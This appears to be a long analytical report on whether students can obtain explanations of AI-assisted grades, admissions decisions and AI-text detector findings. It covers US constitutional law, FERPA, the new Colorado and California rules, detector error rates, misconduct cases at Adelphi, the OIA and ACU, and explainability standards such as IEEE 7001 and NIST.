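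The court rejected the teachers' claims without a trial, as the district had asked, except for the claim about checking scores. It did not specify what the district would have to disclose. It treated a score as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

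The parties settled later in 2017, so no trial took place. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge the scores. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The ruling came from a single trial-level court, so other courts may follow it but don't have to.

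### What would carry over to a student

Only public institutions owe due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, so a student at a private university could not use the Houston argument. At a public one, she would still need to have lost something the Constitution protects. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a public school that suspends a pupil must tell her the charge, explain its evidence if she denies it, and hear her side. This rule would help a student suspended because of an AI-text detector. Such disputes have already led to lawsuits.

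Due process gives students much less help in challenging a mark. In *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), the Court allowed a public medical school to dismiss a student for poor performance without a formal hearing, because it considered academic judgements unsuited to courtroom procedures. Failing one essay would probably not count as a loss of property, and a rejected applicant generally has no place to lose.

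But the Court deferred to academic judgement on the assumption that somebody had exercised it. If a university expelled a student over a series of marks that software proposed and teachers confirmed with a click, she could argue that there was no expert judgement to defer to. The Houston ruling would then be a useful precedent.

Her mark would be easier to check than a Houston score in one respect, because it depends on her essay and not on the results of thousands of other people. But if a large language model gives the same essay 55 on one run and 61 on the next, the student can show that she failed partly by chance, but neither she nor the university can tell which mark was calculated correctly.

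### Inspecting a record under FERPA

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) applies to schools and universities that receive money from federal education programmes, including most private universities. Parents have the right to inspect their child's education records, and the school must comply within 45 days. This right passes to the student when she turns 18 or enters higher education.

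Under FERPA, education records include those that a company keeps on the school's behalf. The student with the failed essay could therefore see her 55, and probably her 5, 3 and 4 if the company stored them. The formula is not a record about her, so FERPA does not give her access to it.

She can also ask for a correction if a record is inaccurate or misleading, and the school must offer her a hearing if it refuses. FERPA is for correcting records, not appealing grades, so she could use it to fix a 65 mistyped as 55 but not to argue that her evidence deserved a 5 instead of a 3.

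FERPA's regulations include a small duty to explain. A school must respond to reasonable requests for "explanations and interpretations of the records". If a student's record shows a 3, the school would have to tell the student that this is a score out of 10 for evidence, but not necessarily why the software gave it.

The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that families cannot sue over a breach of FERPA, so they can only complain to the US Education Department. Applicants have no FERPA rights at a university that rejected them, because the law covers only people who have attended.

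### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that a new law replaced it in May. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about access to "an education enrollment or an education opportunity" if software materially influenced them, meaning that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. A teacher's signature therefore does not by itself remove the duty. A refused university place or a cancelled scholarship easily fits this definition, but a failed essay fits only if the mark closes off an opportunity, such as entry to an advanced course. The law excludes classroom personalisation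 that does not influence such decisions, much as the European Commission's draft guidelines leave out tutoring systems.

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the institution must send the person a notice that describes the decision and the software's role in plain language, even if she has not asked for one. The notice must also explain how she can find out the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data used, how to have errors corrected, and how to have a human reconsider the decision. The statute does not require the institution to give its reasons for the decision.

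The rules implementing the statute may fill this gap. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the attorney general must adopt them before 1 January. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require disclosure of the main reasons "with specificity", any score the outcome was based on, and any inference about the person and the data behind it. Under the draft, a university could not just refer to its internal standards.

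The required detail is still modest. One of the draft's examples of a sufficiently specific reason is that a decision was based on someone's credit score and length of employment. By analogy, a university could tell a refused applicant that it relied on her school grades and an essay score of 55. She would know which factors counted, but not whether a better essay would have earned her a place. She also wouldn't know how much each factor counted, which she would learn under the French list.

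The Colorado Department of Law's proposed rules would also require the disclosure to be accurate and not misleading. Like the EU judgment, this would rule out a fluent but false explanation from a language model. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, an organisation that cannot explain how the AI influenced the decision would break the proposed rules. South Korea, by contrast, requires explanations only as far as technically feasible. If Colorado keeps its stricter approach, a university would have good reason to avoid admissions software it can't explain.

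Business groups have objected to parts of the proposal. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects to a provision in a revised October draft that would let people request their final score or rank. He fears this would help outsiders reverse-engineer a model, a concern that is more reasonable for a simple formula than for a large model.

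Crenshaw also opposes a presumption that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached the same result. He argues that this penalises tools for being accurate, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but a reviewer who approves every output without checking it will also agree. The draft lets the institution rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

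A more serious weakness is that the statute lets an institution withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it has done so. In the EU, an authority or court would have to weigh the company's trade secret against the person's interest in an explanation.

### Which schools the state rules bind

Colorado's duties fall on any "person doing business in Colorado" that uses such software. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the law has no size threshold and includes nonprofits, so it covers private universities. It is unclear from the statute whether a public school district counts as doing business, but the reference to a "district complaint or appeal process" strongly suggests that the legislature meant to include districts.

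The new law makes accommodations for particular sectors, including institutions subject to FERPA (Holland & Knight, 2026). These institutions can send their notices through the channels they already use for student records, and they need no "separate or duplicative" process if they have one that complies with FERPA. The better reading is that this changes only how the information reaches the student, since an ordinary FERPA notice contains nothing about the role of AI in a decision. If a university's existing records procedure were enough, refused applicants would also get nothing, because FERPA doesn't cover them.

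Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law. Until 2030, he must usually give an institution 60 days to correct a violation before taking it to court. He has also said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology take effect on the same day, also cover education, and require more detail than Colorado's statute. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a person can request the system's purpose, its output about her, the parameters that generated the output, and how the business used it. For the essay, "parameters" could well include the weights of 3, 2 and 1.

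Few students will be able to use this right. The rules are part of California's consumer privacy law, which covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. They also apply only if software makes the decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules would therefore not cover the mark of 55 if a teacher read the essay before confirming it.

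The table shows which institutions each set of rules binds.

| Institution | Due process | FERPA | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public school or university | Yes | Yes | Not settled | No |
| Private nonprofit university | No | If it takes federal education funds | Yes | No |
| Large for-profit college | No | If it takes federal education funds | Yes | Yes |

So the institutions that teach most American students are the ones for which the new state rules are least certain to apply.

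### The federal guidance withdrawn in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the US Education Department rescinded 118 guidance documents. Modan (2026) reports in *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* that the department wanted to curb "federal micromanagement" and leave more to state and local leaders. One of the documents was about AI bias, according to *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026).

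That description fits *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the department's Office for Civil Rights published in November 2024. It gave examples of how a school's use of AI could lead to a civil-rights investigation. In one, a teacher relied on an AI-text detector that often misjudged essays by non-native English speakers. Schools could infer that they should check whether their tools treated some groups worse than others. It did not give students a right to an explanation, though an investigation might have forced a school to account for its software.

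The civil-rights laws have not changed, but Education Secretary Linda McMahon wrote that the department would no longer treat the rescinded documents as its interpretation or enforcement position, according to Knott (2026), *ED Rescinds "Outdated" Guidance Docs*. In July, the department had already stopped treating policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The AI document had probably lost much of its force then, because a school that uses a biased detector rarely intends the bias.

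The department asks for little explanation in its newer texts on AI. A July 2025 letter on the use of federal grants set out principles for responsible AI, including transparency in how schools introduce new tools, according to K-12 Dive. This involves disclosing information about a system rather than explaining a student's mark. Since May 2026 the department can also favour AI projects when it awards grants, but Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, stresses that this is neither a regulation nor a mandate. Vendors' voluntary commitments are no easier for families to enforce.

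A much older law, the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, requires a public school that proposes or refuses to change a child's special-education placement to explain why to the parents in writing. The school must also describe each assessment, record or report it relied on. Parents should therefore learn if these included a placement tool's recommendation, and they can challenge the decision at a hearing. The school does not have to explain how the tool arrived at its recommendation, and a pupil outside special education who is placed in a lower mathematics course has no similar right.

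## AI-text detectors: misconduct findings based on an unexplained score

When an AI-text detector flags an essay as machine-written, the student may get a zero or face a misconduct panel. Few of the rights described so far would help her. People normally make the final decision, so the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions often won't apply. The European Commission's draft guidelines also exclude checks of submitted essays from the AI Act's exam-monitoring category. Students mostly have to rely on their university's own rules, and on the courts and ombudsmen that hold the university to them.

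### What the score means

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Some detectors measure this by running the essay through a language model and calculating how probable each word is, given the words before it. After "the results were statistically", for example, "significant" is much more probable than "lumpy". These detectors treat an essay as more likely to be machine-written if its words are mostly predictable.

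Other detectors are classifiers trained on many texts by people and by AI models to tell the two apart. The developer doesn't have to specify which features matter and may not know which ones the classifier uses. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, trained its detector on AI-generated text and about two decades of academic writing, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*. Its competitor Pangram splits a text into segments, gives each one a probability and computes an overall label, as *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes.

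A Turnitin score of 84 per cent means that the software classified 84 per cent of the text as AI-generated, but it is easy to misread as an 84 per cent chance that the student cheated. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) points out that even a correct score doesn't show that the student broke a rule, because she may have used AI in a way that her teacher allowed and that she disclosed.

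The score also gives her nothing specific to answer. A plagiarism report shows the matching passage and its source, so a student can open the source and argue that she quoted it properly. Jonathan Bailey, a plagiarism consultant, makes this comparison in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit* and calls detectors "black boxes". Besides giving a score, Turnitin highlights the sentences it classified as AI-generated, but it doesn't explain why it classified them that way.

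A better explanation of the score might not help much either. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores of two detectors rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary in a text, and fell with the share of numbers and symbols. If a university told a student that her long words had raised her score by 20 points, this feature attribution could be faithful and she could agree with it, but she could still have written the essay herself. A counterfactual explanation, that shorter words would have avoided the flag, would mainly be useful to someone who wants to evade detection.

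The student with the failing mark in the earlier sections could dispute her score of 3 for evidence by pointing to evidence in her essay. A student accused of using AI usually can't defend herself this way, because the text alone rarely proves who wrote it. She needs drafts, notes or a chance to discuss her work.

### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. A detector correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 written by humans. Its false-positive rate, the share of human-written essays it flags, is 2 per cent, but 18 of its 108 flags, or one in six, are wrong.

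The answer depends heavily on how many students cheat. If AI wrote 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would catch 18 and wrongly flag about 20 others, so more than half of its flags would be false. Universities do not know the true number. The UTS article reports that in 10 per cent of Australian submissions, Turnitin classified more than 80 per cent of the text as AI-written, but this estimate also comes from a detector.

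Turnitin's own figures look better than those in the example. In a 2023 white paper cited by the University of Melbourne, the company measured a detection rate of 84.2 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent for whole documents. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, about one flag in 14 would then be false. At a large university, many students would still be falsely flagged. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo to instructors at Washington State University, Davis (2026) notes that the university ran 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin in one semester. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would mean up to 1,485 false flags.

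Several recent tests found even lower false-positive rates for the best commercial detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared detectors on reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used 495 passages written before the release of ChatGPT. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human-written texts from a standard benchmark, and Karr and colleagues used 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The table shows the share of human texts that each detector wrongly flagged. Some of the figures come from two articles in The Decoder, *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* and *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

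| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, longer texts | Almost 0 | 1% or less | 1% or less |
| Epoch AI | 0 | 0 | 3.8% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| Karr and colleagues, older abstracts | 0 | 0 | Not tested |

These are good results, although zero errors in 200 texts is compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5 per cent. They also apply only to these products. Jabarian and Imas found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 per cent of human texts. None of the four tests included Turnitin or used students' coursework. According to AcademicJobs, a 2026 study of 192 texts, some by students writing in English as a foreign language, found that Turnitin was 61 per cent accurate overall. That figure combines false flags with missed AI text and includes texts that people and AI wrote together, so it doesn't show how many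 innocent students Turnitin would flag.

Mixed texts are also the main problem for the better detectors. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of existing abstracts, a use that some universities allow and others forbid. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of the results and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. The researchers then ran AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to evade detectors, after which each detector flagged 4 per cent or less. So a student who openly polishes her own essay with AI could be more likely to be accused than one who has AI write the essay and then disguises it.

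Some detectors label such texts "mixed", and universities have to decide how to treat that label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on real application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled a human essay "AI", but also counting "mixed" labels and accepting less confident results raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold.

It is less clear how often today's detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language. In 2023, Stanford researchers found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of essays by non-native English writers. Critics still cite this figure, including Aformeziem (2026) in *Catching the wrong students*, but the products tested are now more than three years old. The concern is still relevant, because the tests in the table did not report results for second-language writers.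 *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) also argues that academic prose in a second language has recurrent features that make it predictable.

### Disputes in three countries

In November 2024, a professor at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, gave a first-year student a zero for a history essay after Turnitin returned an AI score of 100 per cent. The student, who is autistic, had written the essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. According to the professor's report, the student said that he had used the writing assistant Grammarly but that AI had not fabricated the essay.

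The student sent the university results from two other detectors, both of which gave a 0 per cent chance of AI writing. The university still found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His professor then told him by email that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision. When the student appealed, the officer who had issued the finding replied that a group of faculty had concluded that the professor's evidence and reasoning "meet our standards of evidence". The officer did not say what the evidence showed.

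The judge annulled the finding in January 2026 (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the university had denied the student an adviser of his choice, and that it had failed to consider his two detector results. She also objected that the same officer had decided both the case and the appeal. The university had to remove the violation from his record and cancel the sanction.

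New York courts review a private university's disciplinary decisions only for arbitrariness and for whether the university followed its own rules. The ruling in Marber therefore requires a university with rules like Adelphi's to consider contrary evidence, but the court did not decide whether Turnitin was accurate, whether Adelphi had to explain the score, or how a panel should weigh an unexplained 100 against two unexplained zeros. To weigh them sensibly, the panel would need to know each detector's error rates on essays like this one.

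In England and Wales, students can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) after their university rejects their appeal. On 15 July 2025, the OIA published summaries of six complaints about alleged AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) includes the case of an international student whose assignment Turnitin had flagged. After questioning the student in a viva (an oral examination), the university found that they had used AI without acknowledgement and colluded with another person. The OIA accepted the collusion finding but not the AI finding. The university had not shown what evidence led the panel to its conclusion, which could have made it harder for the student to appeal. It had claimed that the student admitted to translating and paraphrasing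 with AI, but the transcript showed only that they had used Google to find synonyms. It also had not asked for drafts, though its own procedures required this, or considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native writers. The OIA recommended that the university make a fresh decision after giving the student all the relevant information.

In another complaint, an autistic student received a zero after a panel compared the flagged essay with the student's other work. This comparison was no easier for the student to answer than a detector score, because the university had not shared some of the essays it used. The OIA also found that the panel had not given sufficient reasons. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The student had already been cleared once before, after the software flagged an earlier essay. Repeated flags can be weaker evidence than they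 appear, because a writing style that triggers one false flag may well trigger another.

The OIA does not always side with the student. In one case, a student who had not declared using AI for a dissertation admitted it in a viva, which gave the university a reason that did not depend on a detector score. The OIA found the complaint not justified.

The Australian example comes from a press investigation, not a ruling. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a paramedic student at Australian Catholic University whose essay Turnitin had scored at 84 per cent. The student gave the university dozens of pages of evidence. When he asked for its evidence beyond the Turnitin report, it sent him his own essay again without the highlighting. The university eventually cleared him. Another student waited six months to be cleared, and her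 grades were withheld while she applied for nursing jobs.

Australian Catholic University told Bergin that it dismissed about a quarter of all misconduct referrals in 2024, and that it immediately dismissed any case that relied on Turnitin's detector alone. But the journalists obtained emails and documents indicating that it had regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The university switched the detector off in March 2025, according to its *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025).

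### What the rules allow a score to prove

In *AI Writing Detection*, Turnitin acknowledges that its detector may misidentify both human and AI-generated text, and warns that a score should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student".

Some stricter universities apply this limit before anyone accuses the student. At Melbourne, staff need further evidence before they can make an allegation. Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* had a similar rule while Bergin's students were waiting for their results, so staff there apparently did not follow it. Washington State had the same problem. Davis reports that from 2023 to 2025, a third of the AI cases before its hearing boards ended in the student's favour because the accuser had submitted only a detector result. In Canada, Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity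 Investigations* tells instructors to use a detector only to supplement more reliable evidence, if they use one at all.

A ban on using the score alone is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on what counts as other evidence. Melbourne's list includes false references, unusual file metadata and language unusual for the subject or the student's level. An invented reference is independent of the detector and a student can respond to it, but unusual language may be the same feature the detector picked up. Adelphi also considered its student's essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, according to Newsday. A teacher who has just seen a score of 100 per cent may find it easy to notice unusual language.

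The rules also differ on whether students can see the detector's report. At Melbourne, Turnitin shows its result only to staff. It did the same at Washington State before the university cancelled its contract for the detector in early 2026. The OIA's *Casework note* says universities should give students all relevant evidence, including detector reports, and tell them in writing why they are under suspicion. It puts the burden of proof on the university and describes stating which aspect of the work led to the suspicion as good practice.

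None of these texts requires anyone to explain how the detector reached its score. The OIA's approach instead requires the panel to give reasons for its decision. The OIA applied this in a case involving a high Turnitin score and invented references, where the student had supplied earlier drafts and the correct sources. It was concerned that the university had not explained why it found this evidence unpersuasive, and the university agreed to reconsider. Reasons for the decision seem more useful to a student than an explanation of the score, because she can respond to "your drafts do not contain the section on method", while a list of the detector's parameters would tell her little about the case against her.

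### Whether universities should keep using detectors

The case for keeping detectors is that a flag is evidence, even if it is not enough for a finding. In the example of 1,000 essays, the odds that AI wrote a given essay are 1 to 9 before the check. The detector flags 90 per cent of AI-written essays and 2 per cent of the others, so a flag multiplies the odds by 45, to 5 to 1. If the student then produces a full set of dated drafts, and such drafts are 20 times as likely to exist if she wrote the essay herself, the odds fall to 1 to 4 and the panel should clear her. If the panel instead finds invented references, and these are ten times as likely in AI-written essays, the odds rise to 50 to 1.

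Without detectors, universities would depend more on teachers' suspicions, which are also fallible. Davis cites research in which even people experienced at spotting AI text wrongly accused human writers at least 4 per cent of the time. Staff at Washington State objected to losing the detector mid-semester. Their forum post, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, describes substantial unauthorised AI use, especially in online courses and programmes with a lot of writing. The University of Melbourne says critics are often thinking of poor free detectors, or wrongly assume that a high score leads automatically to a finding.

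Opponents can reply that a panel rarely has the numbers this calculation needs. The factor of 45 is an average over all students and could be much smaller for someone who writes formulaic prose or uses a permitted grammar tool. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* cites a 2025 study in which some detectors gave very different scores when they analysed the same text again. The students most determined to cheat can also use a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text to avoid detection.

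For reasons like these, a committee at Boise State University concluded in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026) that universities should not use detector results as evidence at all. Aformeziem lists Waterloo in Canada and Curtin in Australia among the universities that have recently dropped Turnitin's detector. He recommends staged submissions and oral defences instead, though he concedes that they take more staff time per student.

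The better commercial detectors are probably accurate enough to justify a conversation with a student about how she wrote her essay. Using their scores in a misconduct hearing is much harder to justify, unless the university can show how often that detector wrongly flags comparable students' work. If the case would fail without the score, the student is effectively defending herself against a number that neither she nor the panel can examine.

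## Technical standards: can they specify an adequate explanation?

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR defines a "meaningful" explanation. In EU product law, technical standards often supply this kind of detail. For example, the law requires toys to be safe, and European standards set out how to test whether small parts come loose. A similar standard for AI graders could set out what a student must be able to learn about her mark, and how to check that she can.

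No standard appears to specify an adequate explanation yet. Most of the relevant texts describe ways of explaining AI systems and let the organisation choose among them. The European standard on transparency is unfinished.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The process starts with a request from the European Commission. For the AI Act, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft, and the national bodies take comments on it from anyone with an interest, according to slides presented to the Council of the EU. Once the members have approved a final text, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

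The citation gives providers who follow the standard a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Other providers must show compliance another way.

Suppose a cited standard required every AI grader to display a score for each criterion. By following it, the company behind the essay grader could be fairly confident of satisfying Article 13. The school would receive the 5, 3 and 4 along with the mark of 55, but the student might still receive nothing. The presumption applies to the AI system, while Article 86 obliges the school to explain its decision, so buying a compliant grader would not be enough to meet that duty.

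The European Commission's request has the same limit. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists "Transparency and information provisions for users of AI systems" among its subjects, and the user of an AI grading system is the school. The request has no separate item for explanations to the people a system affects.

### Two missed deadlines

According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, and JTC 21 missed that too. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that in late 2025 the Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue standards".

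JTC 21 originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one part of the standard EN 18229. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, shows that each subject now has its own part. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. All three parts were still in development in July. The draft on human oversight went out for comment in August, and the German standards body DIN took comments on it until 7 October. By October, JTC 21 had finished only one of the requested standards, on quality management.

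The finished standard was out for comment in late 2025 and had been published by October 2026. If the others take roughly as long, the human oversight standard will appear in mid-2027, a few months before the high-risk rules apply to education. The transparency standard could easily come later.

According to the European Union's recitals, these delays contributed to postponing the high-risk rules, because the lack of standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new date is fixed, so if the transparency standard is not ready by then, a company selling an essay grader will have to work out for itself what Article 13 requires, without a presumption of conformity.

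The Commission could fill the gap by writing its own "common specifications". The EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked whether it would do so if the standards proved deficient. She has also looked into how the standards committee, JTC 21, works. The committee's minutes and list of participants are not public, and the Commission gave data protection and copyright as the reasons. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

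The human oversight draft will probably help teachers more than students. According to the table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft spends about a page on support for interpreting outputs and on training material, both for "designated persons", who are presumably the staff overseeing the system. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which for the essay grader could mean inserting some obviously wrong marks to see whether teachers still confirm them. None of the headings mentions the person an output is about.

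### What the international texts require

Standards bodies outside the EU process have finished more of their work. The table gives the ISO/IEC editions that Portail Qualité listed in July 2026.

| Text | Edition and type | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | 2025, technical specification | Definitions and a catalogue of explanation methods |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | 2025, international standard | A common vocabulary for facts about a system |
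| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023, international standard | Procedures an organisation must have |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021, standard | Levels of transparency for different groups |
| NIST's four principles | 2021, government report | Properties of a good explanation |

The most detailed text on explanations is ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025). It is a technical specification, which ranks below an international standard and which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or experts are not ready to agree on a full standard. Its stated scope is to describe approaches and methods, and its introduction offers a "non-exhaustive" list of them for organisations that must comply with explainability rules.

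The specification includes the "AI subject", in this case the student, among the stakeholders whose objectives it discusses. It has sections on the audience's expertise, the completeness of an explanation and how to evaluate the part of a system that produces explanations. An annex covers explanations that are too persuasive or contain too much information. A careful developer could use all this to write a good letter about the failed essay, but a careless one could pick an unsuitable method from the catalogue. The British standards body BSI promoted the specification as a way of ensuring that decisions "can be clearly and meaningfully explained to those impacted". The specification can help developers do this, but does not require them to.

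ISO/IEC 12792 deals with transparency in the narrow sense. According to DIN's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), it defines the items of information that someone might disclose about a system and how they matter to different stakeholders. This helps a school compare two graders, because both companies would mean the same thing by each item. But a shared vocabulary does not determine which items the student receives, and an item about the system in general would not explain why she got a 3 for evidence.

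Auditors can certify an organisation against the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001, but these concern how the organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and assessments of how a system affects individuals. The standard also lists controls, some of them about information for users and other interested parties, but an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. *Governing AI in Education* (Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues) describes standards of this kind as "operational scaffolding" for education providers and vendors. A certified company could have a well-documented procedure for sending students whatever reasons its language model wrote. The auditor would check that staff followed the procedure, but not that the reasons were faithful.

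The US agency NIST comes closer to defining an adequate explanation in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

- The system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- The intended audience can understand them.
- They correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- The system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is sufficiently confident.

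The statement that an AI grader "gave each criterion appropriate weight" meets the first principle at most. A language model's paragraph about its own mark may well meet the first two and fail the third. The three scores and the formula meet the first three for any student who can follow the arithmetic. The fourth principle goes beyond explanation. It would help a student who answered an essay question with a dialogue, because a grader trained only on conventional essays should pass her work to a teacher instead of presenting a mark of 41 as reliable.

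However, the NIST principles set no thresholds. If only half the class understands a company's explanation of its marks, the company can still claim to have followed the second principle, and NIST has no role in checking that claim.

### The IEEE 7001 levels for one essay

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, divides transparency into levels that someone can check. It covers autonomous systems, including software, and defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and meaningful to the person who receives it. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the general public, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. The table applies the levels for users to the failed essay.

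| Level | What a user receives | The student | The school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explanation | The mark of 55 | The mark of 55 |
| 1 | General information with example scenarios | A leaflet on the three criteria, with sample essays | A manual with the formula |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A practice site that marks trial essays | Exercises on when to overrule the grader |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system just did | Her 5, 3 and 4, and how they make 55 | The same for any essay in the class |
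| 4 | On request, what the system would do in another situation | With a 6 for evidence, she would have received 61 | How the grader would treat a well-argued essay without sources |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Comments that take account of what she already knows | Notes during marking, suited to the teacher's experience |

The student needs level 3 to contest her mark, because levels 1 and 2 give her only a global explanation. Level 4 is even more useful, because she can choose the counterfactual herself instead of relying on the school's choice. Level 5 is harder to judge. A student who wants to improve might like comments that adapt to her, but for an appeal she would be better off with a fixed explanation that she can show to someone else.

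The school has different priorities. Before a teacher relies on the grader, she should know which kinds of essays it marks inaccurately. She might learn more about this from an afternoon of level 2 exercises than from a hundred level 3 explanations.

IEEE 7001 lets an organisation choose its transparency level for each group. One company could offer students level 1 and another level 4, and both could cite the standard when describing their graders. The levels would be more useful in a law or purchasing contract that required, for example, level 3 for any student whose work counts towards a grade.

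The student may also not qualify as a user, because the teacher operates the grader and the student might never see its interface. If she belongs to the general public instead, the levels that apply to her mainly concern whether people can recognise an autonomous system and learn about its purpose and the data it collects. Meeting them would not get her the score for evidence.

A language model can produce a brief, immediate explanation of any mark, which is roughly what level 3 requires. The word "honest" in the definition of transparency should exclude false explanations, but someone would have to test whether an explanation was true.

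### Standards for learning technology

Education has its own standards committees, which could define an explanation for learners in particular. None of their main standards appears to do so.

IEEE's 2247 series covers adaptive instructional systems, such as tutoring programs that choose the next exercise. IEEE set up four projects, on classifying these systems, exchanging data between them, evaluating them and designing them ethically. Rules about explanations would fit most naturally in the ethics project, but IEEE planned it as a recommended practice, which gives advice rather than requirements. As for evaluation, a tutoring program can be very good at raising pupils' scores without telling any pupil why it kept her on easy material.

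The ISO/IEC committee for learning, education and training, JTC 1/SC 36, has worked mostly on descriptions of learning resources, accessibility and data about learners. ISO/IEC 23988, its code of practice for computer-based assessment, covers scoring, but it dates from 2007, long before schools could use language models to mark essays. ISO/IEC TS 20748-4, a later specification in the committee's series on learning analytics, covers privacy and data protection.

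IEEE 9274.1.1, a standard format for learning records, has no standard field for the reason behind a result. The record of the failed essay could contain the student's identity, the verb "failed", a reference to the essay and a score of 55 out of 100. Developers can add a field for the reason, but its contents might not transfer with the mark if the school moved to a new platform.

Chumachenko and colleagues compared texts on AI from UNESCO, the OECD, the EU, ISO/IEC and other bodies, published or updated by September 2025. They found broad agreement on transparency and accountability, but a persistent lack of education-specific indicators for monitoring whether anyone achieves them.

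### Whether a standard can define adequacy

Some standards experts would say that this gap is unavoidable. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 states that the appropriate way to achieve explainability depends on the context and the characteristics of the stakeholders. A table of scores and weights would help a student who wants to appeal, but would do little for one who only wants to write a better essay, and an 11-year-old might not understand it. A single text prescribed for all of them would probably suit none of them well.

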